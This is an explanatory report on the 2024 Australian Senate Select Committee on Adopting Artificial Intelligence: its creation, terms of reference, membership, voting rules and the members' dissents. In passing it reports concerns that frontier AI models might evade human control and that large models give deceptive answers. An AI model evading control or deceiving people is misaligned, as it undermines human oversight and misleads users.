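# The Australian Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence: how it was set up, its terms of reference and its members

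## What is a Senate select committee, and why did senators want one on AI?

The Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence was a temporary committee of the Australian Senate. The Senate created it on 26 March 2024 to inquire into the uptake of AI in Australia, and it finished its work that November. Eight days before creating it, the Senate had rejected a different AI committee, which the opposition had proposed and would have chaired.

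### The Senate and its committees

Australia's federal Parliament has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, which is the upper house. Whoever has majority support in the House forms the government. The Senate has 76 members, twelve from each of the six states and two from each of the two mainland territories. Voters elect them by proportional representation, which gives small parties and independents a fair chance of a seat and usually leaves the government short of a majority. Both chambers must pass a bill before it can become law, so a government without a Senate majority has to bargain with other senators. It can also lose votes on how the Senate runs itself, including which committees to set up.

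Some Senate committees are permanent, but the Senate sets up a select committee by resolution to look into a single subject, and the committee ends when it has reported. The resolution sets the terms of reference (the list of matters to examine), the number of members, who may nominate them, which side supplies the chair, and the reporting date. The committee then invites written submissions and questions witnesses in public, and it can summon people and documents if necessary. *Committee Work*, a short guide on the website of David Pocock, the independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory, describes committees as a way for organisations, businesses and the community to take part in making policy. Committees can also examine an issue more closely than the time for debate in the chamber allows.

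A committee can make recommendations, but it cannot make law or give orders to a minister. The government normally replies in writing, though it may reject every recommendation or take a very long time to respond. Any influence a committee has comes from the evidence it makes public and from how awkward its findings are to ignore. The position of chair is valuable because the chair presides at the hearings and puts forward the draft report, while members who are outvoted can only attach a dissent.

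A joint select committee has members from both chambers, and both must agree to create it, as they did for a later AI committee on 20 August 2026 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*, a law firm's briefing). An opposition that can gather a majority in the Senate can create a Senate committee without the government's support, but a joint committee also needs the approval of the House of Representatives, where the government had a majority in 2024.

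### Party numbers in March 2024

The Labor Party had governed since May 2022 under Anthony Albanese. Its main opponent was the Coalition, an alliance of the Liberal and National parties. Senators who belong to neither side form the crossbench, and the Australian Greens were the largest group on it.

The site They Vote For You tracks how members of Parliament vote. Its page *Senate Documents* (2024) covers a division (a formal vote with names recorded) at 5.19 pm on 18 March 2024, minutes after the Senate had dealt with the opposition's AI committee. The page lists every seat, so it shows how many seats each group held and how many senators voted at about that time.

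| Group | Senators | Voted at 5.19 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 25 | 18 |
| Coalition | 31 | 24 |
| Greens | 11 | 10 |
| Other crossbenchers | 8 | 4 |
| Vacant seat | 1 | – |

The vacant seat had belonged to Linda White, a Labor senator for Victoria who died on 29 February. The eight other crossbenchers were two senators from the Jacqui Lambie Network, two from Pauline Hanson's One Nation, one from the United Australia Party and three independents, including David Pocock.

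Neither Labor nor the Coalition could set up a Senate committee alone or count on blocking one. With 75 senators in place, a majority of the full chamber was 38. Labor had 25 senators, and all eleven Greens would bring it to only 36. With every senator present, it therefore needed two more crossbenchers unless the Coalition agreed with it. The Coalition had 31 senators, so without Labor or the Greens it needed seven of the other eight crossbenchers.

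### Government policy on AI before the committee

Labor had its own process. The contents list of the committee's final report (Australian Senate, 2024) traces federal AI policy back to a 2019 ethics framework, followed by a National Artificial Intelligence Centre in 2021 and the AI Adopt Program in 2023. None of these was a law about AI. Public interest grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and in June 2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*.

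In that paper, the department observed that Australians were adopting AI slowly by international standards and put this down partly to low public confidence in the technology, according to the Australian Senate's *Introduction and background*, the first chapter of the final report. The department also asked whether Australia needed further regulation, and suggested first working out how far existing law already protected people, including consumer, corporate, criminal, copyright and privacy law.

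The government gave an interim response in January 2024. It said it was considering mandatory safeguards for AI in high-risk settings and wanted to leave low-risk uses largely alone. In February it announced an expert group to advise it on possible safeguards. By the time the Senate voted on a committee, the government had consulted the public but had not legislated.

The Coalition regarded this as drift. It made the complaint most fully about seven months after the expert group was announced, when the government opened another round of consultation. Fletcher and Coleman (2024), two of the opposition's shadow ministers, called Labor's approach "meandering and indecisive" and said that roundtables, reports and advisory bodies were not the action the issue needed. The criticism is slightly inconsistent with the Coalition's own request for a committee, since a committee also only hears evidence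 and writes a report. But while a minister chooses the members of an expert group and receives its advice, a parliamentary committee includes the minister's opponents, who can question officials in public, and it reports to Parliament.

### McGrath's proposals and the vote of 18 March

James McGrath, a Liberal National Party senator for Queensland, was the first to ask for an AI committee. On 26 February 2024 he gave notice of a motion for a Joint Select Committee on the Opportunities and Threats Arising from Artificial Intelligence. A version of the proposal came to a vote three weeks later.

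Senate Hansard (2024), the official transcript of debates, records that McGrath moved his motion at 5.08 pm on 18 March. "Risks" had replaced "Threats" in the title. The committee was to examine the opportunities and risks of AI for the economy (jobs, skills, productivity and financial markets), for national security, defence and cybersecurity, and for democratic institutions, including through misinformation. It was to do the same for privacy, copyright, health and wellbeing. It was also to consider the growth of AI in Australia and overseas, the effect of other countries' regulation on Australia's position, the workforce Australia would need, possible reforms, and "alternative technological innovations to AI". The final report was due by 29 November 2024.

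The committee would have had eight members. The government and the opposition would each have nominated three from either chamber, including at least one senator. Crossbench senators would have chosen one member, and crossbenchers in the House of Representatives another. Other parliamentarians could have joined as participating members, who could have taken part in hearings and private deliberations but not voted.

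Under the motion, the Leader of the Opposition in the Senate would nominate the chair and the government would nominate the deputy chair. The chair would also have a casting vote, a second vote used to break ties. On a committee of eight, the Coalition would have needed only one of the two crossbenchers to win a contested vote, because the chair could break a four-four tie in its favour, while Labor would have needed both. The motion also required at least one government member and one non-government member to be present at any private meeting. This would have stopped the Coalition from meeting and deciding things alone, but it would not have helped Labor win votes.

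James McGrath set out his reasons in a press release the same day, *Labor & Greens Reject Inquiry Into Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He compared AI with the steam engine and expected it to create jobs and raise productivity in manufacturing, banking, health care and education. He also called it a severe threat to Australia's sovereignty, national security and job security. He argued that Parliament was "perfectly positioned" to study AI through a multi-party committee, whose findings could help design regulation.

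The Senate voted the motion down after little time for debate. The division on the next item, at 5.19 pm, came eleven minutes after McGrath rose. McGrath blamed Labor and the Greens, and the attendance that afternoon suggests that the Greens' votes were decisive. In the 5.19 pm division, 24 Coalition and 18 Labor senators took part, so Labor alone would probably have lost. With the ten Greens, it would have had 28 votes. McGrath would also have had 28 if all four of the other crossbenchers had backed him, but a tied motion fails in the Senate. These figures come from the next vote, not the one on the committee, and a few senators either way could have changed the result.

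The Greens were not voting with Labor out of habit, since they sided with the Coalition in the 5.19 pm division over documents that the education minister had not produced. Labor lost that division by 38 votes to 18.

David Pocock, who later became one of the three sponsors of the committee that the Senate did create, is listed as "abstained" on McGrath's motion in the *Voting Record* (2024) on his own website. The site appears to use that word for anyone who did not vote, so he probably was not deliberately refusing to take sides. For a division earlier the same day, David Pocock (2024) lists 4 ayes, 37 noes and 35 abstentions, which add up to all 76 seats, including the vacant one. They Vote For You marks him "Absent" in the division after McGrath's, but that label is no more precise, since the same page applies it to the late Linda White.

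The pattern of his votes is better evidence. Pocock voted repeatedly earlier in the day, then missed four divisions in a row, beginning with McGrath's motion and ending with a Greens motion on offshore gas and the environment, which senators were still debating at 5.57 pm. Climate policy was central to his politics, so he probably had a view on that last motion. He was most likely out of the chamber for an hour or so. However, he did not have formal leave, as he was not among the senators granted it just before McGrath spoke, so he may have chosen to stay away from the vote on the committee.

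The sources also conflict over what the Senate rejected. The transcript shows that it was McGrath's motion of 18 March for a joint committee, and both his press release and Pocock's voting record also describe the motion that way. The Australian Senate's *Procedural Information Bulletin No. 380* (2024), the chamber's own summary of the sittings, could suggest otherwise if read alone. It describes the joint committee notice of 26 February as "later withdrawn", and then describes a notice of 18 March for a Senate select committee of eight senators, with three from the opposition, three from the government and two from the crossbench.

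The two plans also differ in their details, so a simple slip in the bulletin is unlikely. The deputy chair would have come from the government in the joint committee but from the crossbench in the Senate one. Senators ordinarily give notice of a motion on one day and move it on a later one, so a notice given on 18 March would not have been ready for a vote that afternoon. Most likely McGrath lost the vote on the joint committee and put forward the Senate version as a second attempt, or had it ready in case he lost. A Senate committee would not have needed the consent of the House of Representatives, and the offer of the deputy's post gave crossbenchers a reason to support it. It is unclear how the joint committee came to a vote if McGrath had withdrawn his notice of it. The title changed from "Threats" to "Risks", so he may have replaced the February notice with a revised one.

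After the defeat, James McGrath said that Labor and the Greens were "not open to an inquiry" on something of such magnitude, and that their approach was to "stick their head in a bucket of sand". Both parties had voted against the inquiry, but on 26 March their senators, together with Pocock, secured an AI committee of their own, with a government chair. They had probably objected less to holding an inquiry than to the Coalition running it.

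## How was the committee established, and what was it asked to examine?

The Senate created the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024, the week after Labor and the Greens voted down James McGrath's proposal. Senators Tim Ayres (Labor), David Shoebridge (Greens) and David Pocock (independent) put forward the motion. The Senate dealt with it in less than 15 minutes, and nobody made a speech about the terms of reference.

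### The two votes of 26 March

Anne Urquhart, a Labor senator for Tasmania, moved the motion to establish the committee on behalf of its three sponsors. The motion provided for six members, with a chair from the government and a deputy chair from the Greens or the other crossbenchers.

McGrath immediately moved an amendment with two parts. The first would have added two items to the terms of reference. One covered the national security risks of AI, including cyber security, misinformation and disinformation, and the other was "any related matters". The second would have made the deputy chair a member of the opposition.

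The amendment failed by 28 votes to 31, and the Senate then passed the original motion by 33 to 26.

| Senators | Votes | On the amendment | On the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 18 | Against | For |
| Greens | 11 | Against | For |
| David Pocock and Lidia Thorpe (independents) | 2 | Against | For |
| Jacqui Lambie and Tammy Tyrrell (Jacqui Lambie Network) | 2 | For | For |
| Coalition | 23 | For | Against |
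| One Nation and United Australia Party | 3 | For | Against |

The same 59 senators voted both times, and the numbers changed only because Lambie and Tyrrell backed McGrath's amendment and then, when it failed, backed the committee. Neither spoke before the votes, but presumably they preferred his version and would rather have this committee than none.

Labor and the Greens had 29 votes to McGrath's 28, so the amendment would still have failed if Pocock and Thorpe had not voted. If they had sided with McGrath, it would have passed by 30 votes to 29.

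The vote is weak evidence of what senators thought about national security, because it decided both parts of the amendment at once. A senator who was happy to add the subject but wanted a crossbencher as deputy chair had a good reason to vote no. The Australian Senate's bulletin on these sittings mentions the attempt to change the deputy chair but not the two extra terms.

In a one-minute statement between the votes, McGrath told the Senate that the Coalition had proposed its own committee after negotiations with Labor, in "a serious attempt to take the politics out of artificial intelligence". He said Labor and the Greens had refused, and then "something happened over the weekend". He accused Labor of partisan and personal politics, and all three sponsoring groups of contempt for the Senate. The President of the Senate told him to withdraw a remark, and he did. None of the sponsors replied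 before the vote.

McGrath had some grounds for complaint, because the Coalition was the largest group in the Senate and the motion gave it neither the chair nor the deputy chair. But the committee he proposed would have had an opposition chair with a casting vote, so it was partisan too. His remark about the weekend is plausible, since 26 March was a Tuesday and the sponsors would normally have given notice by the Monday. Nobody in the chamber confirmed or denied that he had negotiated with Labor.

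It is also unclear who had the idea for the new committee. The reporter Brandon How, in *Parliament launches second inquiry into AI*, described it as a "government-supported push by the Greens". The motion lists Ayres first and a Labor senator moved it, so by then Labor was at least a full partner. (The other inquiry in How's headline was into generative AI in education. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or other content.)

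### The seven terms of reference

The Australian Senate's *Terms of reference* begin with a general instruction to report on the opportunities and impacts for Australia of its uptake of AI, then list seven specific matters. The committee addressed these matters in an interim report in October 2024 and a final report that November, though the chapters do not follow the order of the list.

| Term | Subject | Opportunity or risk | Where the committee mainly dealt with it |
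|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Recent trends and opportunities in AI, particularly generative AI | Opportunity | Final report, chapter 3 |
| (b) | Risks and harms, including bias, discrimination and error | Risk | Final report, chapter 2 |
| (c) | How other countries are trying to reduce the risks | Risk | Final report, chapter 2 |
| (d) | Uses that benefit citizens, the environment or the economy, for example in health and climate | Opportunity | Final report, chapters 3 and 4 |
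| (e) | A responsible AI industry in Australia | Opportunity | Final report, chapter 3 |
| (f) | Threats to democracy and trust in institutions from generative AI | Risk | Interim report |
| (g) | Effects on the environment and ways to limit them | Mostly risk | Final report, chapter 6 |

The list is divided fairly evenly between opportunities and risks. It differs in emphasis from McGrath's proposal of 18 March, which included jobs, defence, privacy and copyright but did not single out bias or the environment. The new list mentions the environment twice, or three times counting climate management. That probably reflects the priorities of the Greens and Pocock, although Labor also had to agree to the wording.

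The committee addresses terms (b) and (c) in *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, the second chapter of its final report. The chapter repeats examples of bias from an earlier government paper, such as recruitment software that favoured men and grading software that favoured students at better-performing schools. It also explains that generative AI makes things up because it predicts plausible output and does not look up facts. It then surveys policy in Canada, the European Union, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States, China and South Korea.

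This survey had some relevance to the committee's main recommendation, a single new law covering high-risk uses of AI across the economy. The committee acknowledged that such a law might duplicate existing rules, but counted among its benefits consistency with what the European Union, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States were doing or planning.

*Developing the AI industry in Australia*, the third chapter of the Senate committee's report, covers most of the terms of reference on opportunities. It reports that 544 Australian companies had AI products and services as their main business in 2023, and that about 85 per cent of AI companies had 50 or fewer employees. The term of reference on industry referred only to a responsible AI industry, but the committee also considered "sovereign capability", meaning Australia's ability to meet its own AI needs without relying on other countries,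 and whether Australia should build its own large general-purpose model.

In term (d), the Senate asked the committee to examine beneficial uses of AI, such as those in health. The committee discussed such uses, but in chapter 4 it treated health care as a high-risk sector where it had to weigh great benefits against very serious dangers. The Senate had roughly divided the terms into opportunities and risks, but the committee did not keep to that division.

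Term (f) was the only term of reference to receive its own report, the interim report. The committee's Coalition members, McGrath and Reynolds, noted in their *Dissenting report* that the interim report "solely considers the impacts of AI on democracy" and limited their comments to that subject.

### How submitters read the terms

Submissions were due by 10 May, about six weeks after the vote. Global Compliance News (2024), a site where Baker McKenzie lawyers write for businesses, presented the inquiry as an important opportunity for companies to influence AI regulation. Its summary slightly widened the terms of reference, adding investment to the term on a responsible industry and extending the term on democracy from generative AI to all AI.

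Organisations took part even when the terms of reference did not mention their main concern. The Copyright Agency's *Senate Committee AI inquiry announced* (2024), a notice from a body that licenses the work of writers and artists, set out the terms two days after the vote. The terms do not mention copyright, but the agency made a submission, expressing hope that creators would be able to license their work to developers of Australian AI tools.

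Good Ancestors, an Australian group that campaigns on AI safety, also thought the inquiry could cover its subject. Its *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* highlights the terms on risks, international approaches and democracy, and calls the inquiry "an opportunity to increase focus on the importance of AI safety". The group's submission dealt with the misuse of AI and the loss of human control over it. It proposed a national institute to test advanced systems and changes to biosecurity rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA.

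Academic researchers stayed closer to the terms of reference, at least in their headings. *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (Weatherall, Angus and colleagues, 2024), written for a national research centre on automated decision-making, has sections on six of the seven terms but no separate section on democracy. Its "Risks and harms" section covers bias and error, as the Senate had asked, but also the concentration of power in a few companies, the control of autonomous systems, deceptive answers from large models, and the use of copyrighted material for profit without a fair share going to its owners. Term (b), on risks and harms, was broad enough to cover almost any harm a submitter wanted to raise.

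### Subjects the terms left out

The seven terms do not mention copyright, work, privacy, national security or catastrophic risk. They also lack a catch-all clause on related matters, which such lists commonly include. The Australian Parliament's *Terms of Reference* (2024) for an inquiry into AI in the public sector and the Australian Senate's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) both have one, as did the motion on excess deaths that followed the AI vote. Pocock co-sponsored that motion, so he probably did not object to the words themselves, even though he had just voted against adding much the same ones to the AI terms. This is another sign that the disagreement over McGrath's amendment was about the deputy chair.

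The omission mattered less than it might seem, because the committee had to cover the seven listed matters but could also examine others. Its general instruction was to report on the opportunities and impacts of the uptake of AI, "including consideration of" those seven. Job losses are plainly an impact of that uptake. It is less clear that the instruction covers a foreign government using AI to attack Australian networks, because that is not uptake in Australia. McGrath's term on national security would have clearly covered such attacks.

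The committee interpreted its terms of reference freely. For example, it devoted the fifth chapter of its final report to automated decision-making, although no term mentions the subject. The first chapter defines automated decision-making as the use of automated systems in any part of a decision. The system might make the final decision, recommend one to an official, guide the official through the relevant facts and law, or help to establish the facts.

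Many such systems involve no AI. The same chapter defines AI as a system that produces its outputs "without explicit programming", so a program that calculates a benefit payment from rules a programmer wrote would not count as AI. The committee acknowledged that automated systems "may or may not employ AI", but decided that the subject was "broadly understood as engaging the inquiry's terms of reference". It did not say which term. It took its reason from the government's 2023 discussion paper, which said that policies on AI might also reduce the risks of automated decisions made without AI.

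This is a loose interpretation of the terms of reference, since AI policy might improve many things that are not AI. The practical case for including automated decision-making is stronger. Weatherall and colleagues also distinguished it from AI, but when they studied its use by governments in New South Wales, they found it hard to tell where such a system begins and ends. To exclude every system without AI, the committee would first have had to find out how each one worked. People affected by a wrong decision would also face many of the same problems whether or not the system used AI.

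The Australian Senate committee's report gave even more space to work and copyright, in its fourth chapter, *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*. Unions gave evidence about job losses, automated rosters and surveillance, while employers' groups argued that AI would assist far more workers than it replaced. When the committee asked Amazon about its monitoring of staff, the company said it did not use in Australia the technology for which the French data protection authority had fined it €32 million.

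The committee questioned the large technology companies about copyright. A Google executive conceded at a hearing that the company trained its AI on copyrighted work without permission or payment. Amazon would not disclose its sources, and Meta said it had used too much data to know what was protected. The committee's recommendations on copyright attracted a good deal of attention. The news agency AAP headlined its report on the inquiry's 13 recommendations *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright ‘pirates’*, and iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* mentioned payment for copyrighted data in the line below its headline.

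Catastrophic risk received much less space, in a section that takes up only four of Chapter 2's 178 numbered paragraphs. The section describes "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which might help someone design chemical weapons or might evade human control. It also notes that Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which governments recognised that such models could cause catastrophic harm. In its conclusions, the committee called preventing catastrophic uses "a key consideration" for regulation.

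The recommendation closest to that concern was to classify all general-purpose models as high-risk, but the concern does not appear to have driven it. In the paragraph explaining the recommendation, the committee cited secrecy, market power, the taking of copyrighted and personal data, the wide range of possible uses, and the companies' evasive answers to its questions. That paragraph does not mention weapons or loss of control.

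Chapter 2 also contains little on national security. Its clearest passage on the subject, in the section on privacy, quotes a warning from the Department of Home Affairs that hostile actors would try to steal personal data to improve their own AI models, and could use such models against Australian networks and people. The discussion of sovereign capability in chapter 3 also touches on security, since a model built and run in Australia would keep sensitive data in the country and depend less on foreign suppliers.

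The thin coverage of national security probably had more to do with the evidence the committee received and its members' interests than with the defeat of McGrath's amendment. Copyright and work were also missing from the terms of reference, yet the committee examined both at length. Unions and creative organisations made detailed complaints, and the companies' refusal to answer questions gave senators a reason to keep asking. Still, the amendment would have required the committee to address national security as a separate subject. The committee dealt somewhere with every subject listed in its terms, but it covered others only if it chose to take an interest.

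The Coalition members argued in their dissent on the interim report that any policy on AI should protect national security, cyber security and democratic institutions without holding back jobs and productivity. McGrath and Reynolds repeated the point in their *Dissenting report* on the final report and added intellectual property to the list.

Parliament included both subjects in the terms of reference when it set up its joint committee on AI in August 2026, this time on the Coalition's initiative and with the government's support. Webb and colleagues count 13 areas for that committee to examine, including national security, data sovereignty and the use of Australian creative work to train AI. The Coalition's statement welcoming the decision, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026), puts national security first among the matters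 the committee would explore.

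## Who sat on the committee, and how did its rules share out power?

The committee had six voting members: two Labor senators, two from the Coalition, one Green and one independent. A Labor senator chaired it. Labor's two members could win a contested vote with the support of one crossbencher, while the Coalition's two needed both.

### Seats and votes

The resolution of 26 March, which OpenAustralia reproduces in full, let the government's leader in the Senate nominate two members, the opposition's leader two and the Greens' leader one. The other minor-party and independent senators nominated one between them. The members had to elect a government nominee as chair and a crossbencher as deputy chair. McGrath had tried to win the deputy chair position for the Coalition.

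These shares only roughly matched the parties' numbers in the Senate. Labor held a third of the filled seats in March 2024 and got a third of the committee. An exactly proportional split would have given the Coalition about two and a half members and the crossbench about one and a half. Each got two, which favoured the crossbench.

The chair had a casting vote when the members' votes were tied. With everyone present, the main possibilities were:

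| Labor's two members voted with | Against | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crossbencher | The Coalition and the other crossbencher | 3–3 | Labor wins on the chair's casting vote |
| Nobody | The Coalition and both crossbenchers | 2–4 | Labor loses |
| The Coalition | Both crossbenchers | 4–2 | The crossbenchers lose |

This arithmetic assumes that the chair voted as an ordinary member and then voted again to break a tie. The resolution does not say this explicitly, but it is the natural reading. If the chair had voted only on ties, five members would have voted at a full meeting, so a tie would have required an abstention. Labor would also have gained nothing from holding the chair, because it would have had one ordinary vote to the Coalition's two, and the Coalition would have needed only one crossbencher to win.

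McGrath's proposed committee of eight would have worked in much the same way, with the parties reversed.

When the chair was absent, the deputy chair took over, with the casting vote. A member who could not attend could appoint a participating member as a substitute. If the chair had missed a meeting and sent a Labor substitute, who would presumably have had a vote, the Greens' deputy chair could have carried a motion with the support of either Labor or the Coalition. McGrath's amendment would have given the casting vote at such a meeting to a Coalition senator. The deputy chair's post therefore had some value, but a Labor chair could keep the casting vote by attending.

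As in McGrath's plan, participating members had no vote, but they counted towards the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, if most of the full members were absent. The resolution set no limit on the number of participating members, so any party could have more people at meetings without changing the balance of votes.

### The members

The Senate appointed the six members on 27 March 2024, and the next day they elected Tony Sheldon as chair and David Shoebridge as deputy chair, according to the Senate's statistical record, *Work of Committees* (2024). The *Members* page of the committee's final report lists everyone who served.

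| Senator | Party | State or territory | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Sheldon | Labor | New South Wales | Chair |
| David Shoebridge | Greens | New South Wales | Deputy chair |
| James McGrath | Liberal National Party | Queensland | Member |
| Linda Reynolds | Liberal | Western Australia | Member |
| David Pocock | Independent | Australian Capital Territory | Member |
| Fatima Payman | Labor | Western Australia | Member until July 2024 |
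| Lisa Darmanin | Labor | Victoria | Member from July 2024 |
| Varun Ghosh | Labor | Western Australia | Participating member |

Several of them already worked together. Sheldon, Shoebridge, Reynolds and Payman were all on a select committee on disaster resilience at the time.

The members' questions show some of their interests. The Australian Senate's *Answers to Questions on Notice* lists 16 written answers from witnesses who appeared in May 2024. Shoebridge asked seven of the questions, Pocock asked four, and Pocock and McGrath asked one together. Sheldon asked two, Payman and Ghosh one each, and Reynolds none. These counts are only a rough guide, because the list leaves out every question that a witness answered on the spot.

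Sheldon had led the Transport Workers' Union before he entered the Senate. His two listed questions were to CSIRO, the national science agency, about how long safeguards would take to put in place, and to the Gradient Institute, which researches responsible AI, about the decline of Australian AI. He added no comments to either report, so the reports are the best evidence of his position. Their close attention to rostering, surveillance and job losses fits his union background, though the unions' evidence would have led any chair to focus on these issues.

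Shoebridge's questions covered more ground. He asked the corporate regulator about AI's disruption of established markets, CSIRO about ethics, standards and its own capacity to develop AI, and the Australian National University about South Korea's ban on deepfakes in elections. (Deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people.)

He has kept up this interest since the inquiry. In the Australian Greens' *Productivity report fails community and culture by listening only to big business* (2025), he accused the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, of using overly optimistic financial projections to avoid proper AI rules. The Australian Greens (2026) made him their spokesperson on digital rights and AI that September, when he called for an AI minister, an AI Act, and AI that Australians own and control.

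Pocock, a former captain of the national rugby union team, had a personal reason to worry about faked election material. On 4 July 2024 he told the Senate that at the previous election the campaign group Advance Australia had manipulated a photo of him to make him look like a member of a political party, and had put it up around Canberra. According to Senate Hansard, he urged senators to "rule out the use of deepfakes and voice clones in elections", and admitted that the electoral reform bill he was promoting that morning did not do so. At the May hearings he had asked the Australian Electoral Commission about the transparency of political advertising on social media. He had also asked what it would cost Australia to build its own large AI models.

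McGrath had already described AI as both a great economic opportunity and a threat to national security. His one listed question, shared with Pocock, was to CSIRO about the technology behind large language models, the systems that power chatbots. Reynolds was defence minister from 2019 to 2021. She and McGrath issued their statements on AI jointly, so it is hard to separate her views from his. Their emphasis on hostile foreign governments would fit either his earlier remarks or her time as defence minister.

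There is less evidence about the other Labor senators. Payman asked a university policy centre about a New York law on independent audits of AI systems. Ghosh asked CSIRO about open-source models, which outside developers can download and adapt. As a participating member, he gave Labor a third senator at hearings but could not vote. Darmanin, another former union leader, joined after the May hearings and added no comments to either report.

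### Payman's departure

Payman left the committee because of a dispute over Palestine. On 25 June 2024 she voted against her own party, Labor, to support a Greens motion on recognising Palestine. Labor suspended her from its caucus, the meeting of its members of Parliament. The Australian Senate's *Procedural Information Bulletin No. 382* (2024) records that she then abstained from voting for some days. On 4 July she announced her resignation from the party to sit as an independent.

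Labor had a practical reason to replace Payman on the committee. If she had kept her seat as an independent, Sheldon would have been Labor's only reliable vote. He would have needed two of the three senators outside the major parties (Shoebridge, Pocock and Payman) to win a contested vote, instead of one of two. With Darmanin in the seat, Labor had two votes again. Payman could have returned as a participating member, since any independent senator could nominate one, but neither report lists her as one.

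The *Members* page in the committee's interim report dates the change to 24 June, but the one in its final report dates it to 4 July.

The later date is almost certainly right. *Work of Committees* also gives 4 July for both Payman's departure and Darmanin's appointment. An earlier set of statistics, the Australian Senate's *Select Committees administered by the Senate Committee Office* (2024), still lists Payman as a member on 30 June. The Australian Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2024) for 4 July records changes to committee memberships but does not name the committees. Another Labor senator took Payman's place on the disaster resilience committee the same day.

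The date in the interim report also makes little sense, because the same page labels Payman an independent. On 24 June she was still a Labor senator and had not yet crossed the floor. The mistake probably arose because Darmanin took her seat in the Senate that day, filling the vacancy left by Linda White's death. Whoever compiled the page may have used that date for the committee as well.

Payman was therefore a member for the two hearings in May, and Darmanin for the four held between July and September.

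### How the members divided over the interim report

The committee issued its interim report on AI and elections in October 2024. Every member except Sheldon and Darmanin attached a statement to the report. Dudley-Nicholson wrote in the AAP article *AI deepfake ads set to screen during federal election* that the report had "failed to secure the endorsement of a majority of its members".

That is a fair summary of the members' opinions, but it could mislead about the procedure. The AAP story called Shoebridge's statement a dissenting report, but he and Pocock both filed additional comments. Only McGrath and Reynolds formally dissented. To pass the report over their opposition, Labor needed one crossbencher to vote for it, or both to abstain, since the chair could also break a two-two tie. Shoebridge and Pocock probably thought the report was too weak but preferred it to none.

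They complained mainly about timing, because the report recommended voluntary codes on labelling AI content before the next election, due in 2025, but put off any legal restrictions until the election after that. In *Additional comments from the Australian Greens*, Shoebridge pointed out that a deepfake of the prime minister would be legal as long as it carried the authorisation that electoral law requires.

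Shoebridge wanted a ban on unauthorised AI-generated videos of candidates, starting when the election was formally called and ending the day after the vote. There would have been exceptions for satire, parody, fair criticism, news reporting and legal proceedings, and the ban would have lapsed when the new Parliament began. He accepted that passing a law so quickly would be hard but thought the risk justified the haste.

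Pocock went further in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* and asked for a ban on any generative AI content in election material. He argued that Australia had held 47 federal elections without generative AI and could hold one more while Parliament worked out proper safeguards. He also wanted mandatory codes, a law on truth in political advertising, and a requirement that political parties disclose whether they might use voters' personal data to train AI.

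Pocock's ban would have been simpler to state than Shoebridge's, but it would also have covered harmless uses, such as a candidate using AI to draft a leaflet. Shoebridge's was narrower and easier to defend on free speech grounds, but it covered only videos, so it might not have applied to a cloned voice in a phone call or radio advertisement.

Shoebridge wrote that the Greens had proposed their ban as an amendment to the report. The voting rules help explain why the report does not include it. The two crossbenchers could decide the result when Labor and the Coalition disagreed, but could not pass anything that both sides opposed. Labor's members preferred to wait, and the Coalition's members objected to bans on political speech.

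McGrath and Reynolds had no objection in principle to the interim report's proposals for voluntary codes or for applying the planned safeguards for high-risk AI to elections, but reserved their final position until after the United States election that November. They welcomed a review of deepfake laws as long as it did not lead to rushed legislation. But they strongly opposed the recommendation that tied rules on AI content to the government's plans on misinformation and truth in political advertising. They warned that "the cure will be worse than the disease", arguing that people should judge political claims for themselves and that no government body could do it fairly.

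### How the members divided over the final report

The final report followed on 26 November. McGrath and Reynolds dissented again, while Shoebridge and Pocock again filed additional comments.

By then the Coalition members had concluded that the danger AI posed to Australian democracy was probably not imminent, because AI seemed to have had little effect on the American election result. They now opposed the voluntary codes they had accepted in principle in October, but supported applying the high-risk safeguards to elections.

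McGrath and Reynolds made their best argument against a government bill that would have required a notice on electoral material "substantially or entirely created or modified using digital technology". The bill did not define AI, and they thought even the committee's definition was broad enough to include predictive text and adjustments to images. Campaigns would then put the notice on everything to be safe, and voters would learn nothing from it. This is a good objection to a loosely drafted labelling rule, but it is weaker against a narrow ban on fake videos of candidates.

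The Coalition members dissented, but they supported four of the final report's 13 recommendations, including more consultation on payment for creative workers and a coordinated approach to data centres. Their support for one of the four, on applying health and safety law to AI at work, covered only risks they considered legitimate. A union body had described the monitoring of keystrokes and emails as dehumanising, and the Coalition members disagreed.

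The only recommendation they opposed outright was to treat AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk. They thought this would burden businesses with red tape and reduce the productivity gains from AI.

They thought a dedicated AI law, the committee's main recommendation, should be a last resort, for gaps that Parliament could not fill by amending existing laws. They also saw no need for a list of high-risk uses if the law stated its general principles well enough. Without the list, the law would lose the proposed explicit mention of general-purpose models, so companies and regulators might argue over whether the principles covered those models.

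McGrath and Reynolds also accused the government of "complete inaction" on AI. This is slightly at odds with their reluctance to support a new law, although a government could have done a good deal by amending existing laws. They made no numbered recommendations, whereas Shoebridge and Pocock made four each.

In their additional comments on the final report, the Australian Greens praised the "genuine curiosity" of the senators involved but found it a little disappointing that the report proposed no overall strategy. Shoebridge, who signed the comments, thought the focus on high-risk AI neglected more ordinary uses of AI, which he considered often positive but never free of risk. He asked for consultation on a national AI strategy and for a plan to limit AI's environmental effects, including new building standards for data centres.

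He also raised a problem with contracts that he thought the report had missed. Companies were reinterpreting agreements with voice actors and writers, including some that predated generative AI, as permission to use their work in AI systems. He wanted the government to issue guidance against this.

Shoebridge also recommended that government let automated systems decide without human involvement only when the people affected would be better off. He had in mind the distrust left by Robodebt, in which the government used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare debts that many people did not owe. His test would presumably allow a computer to approve a payment but not to issue a debt notice.

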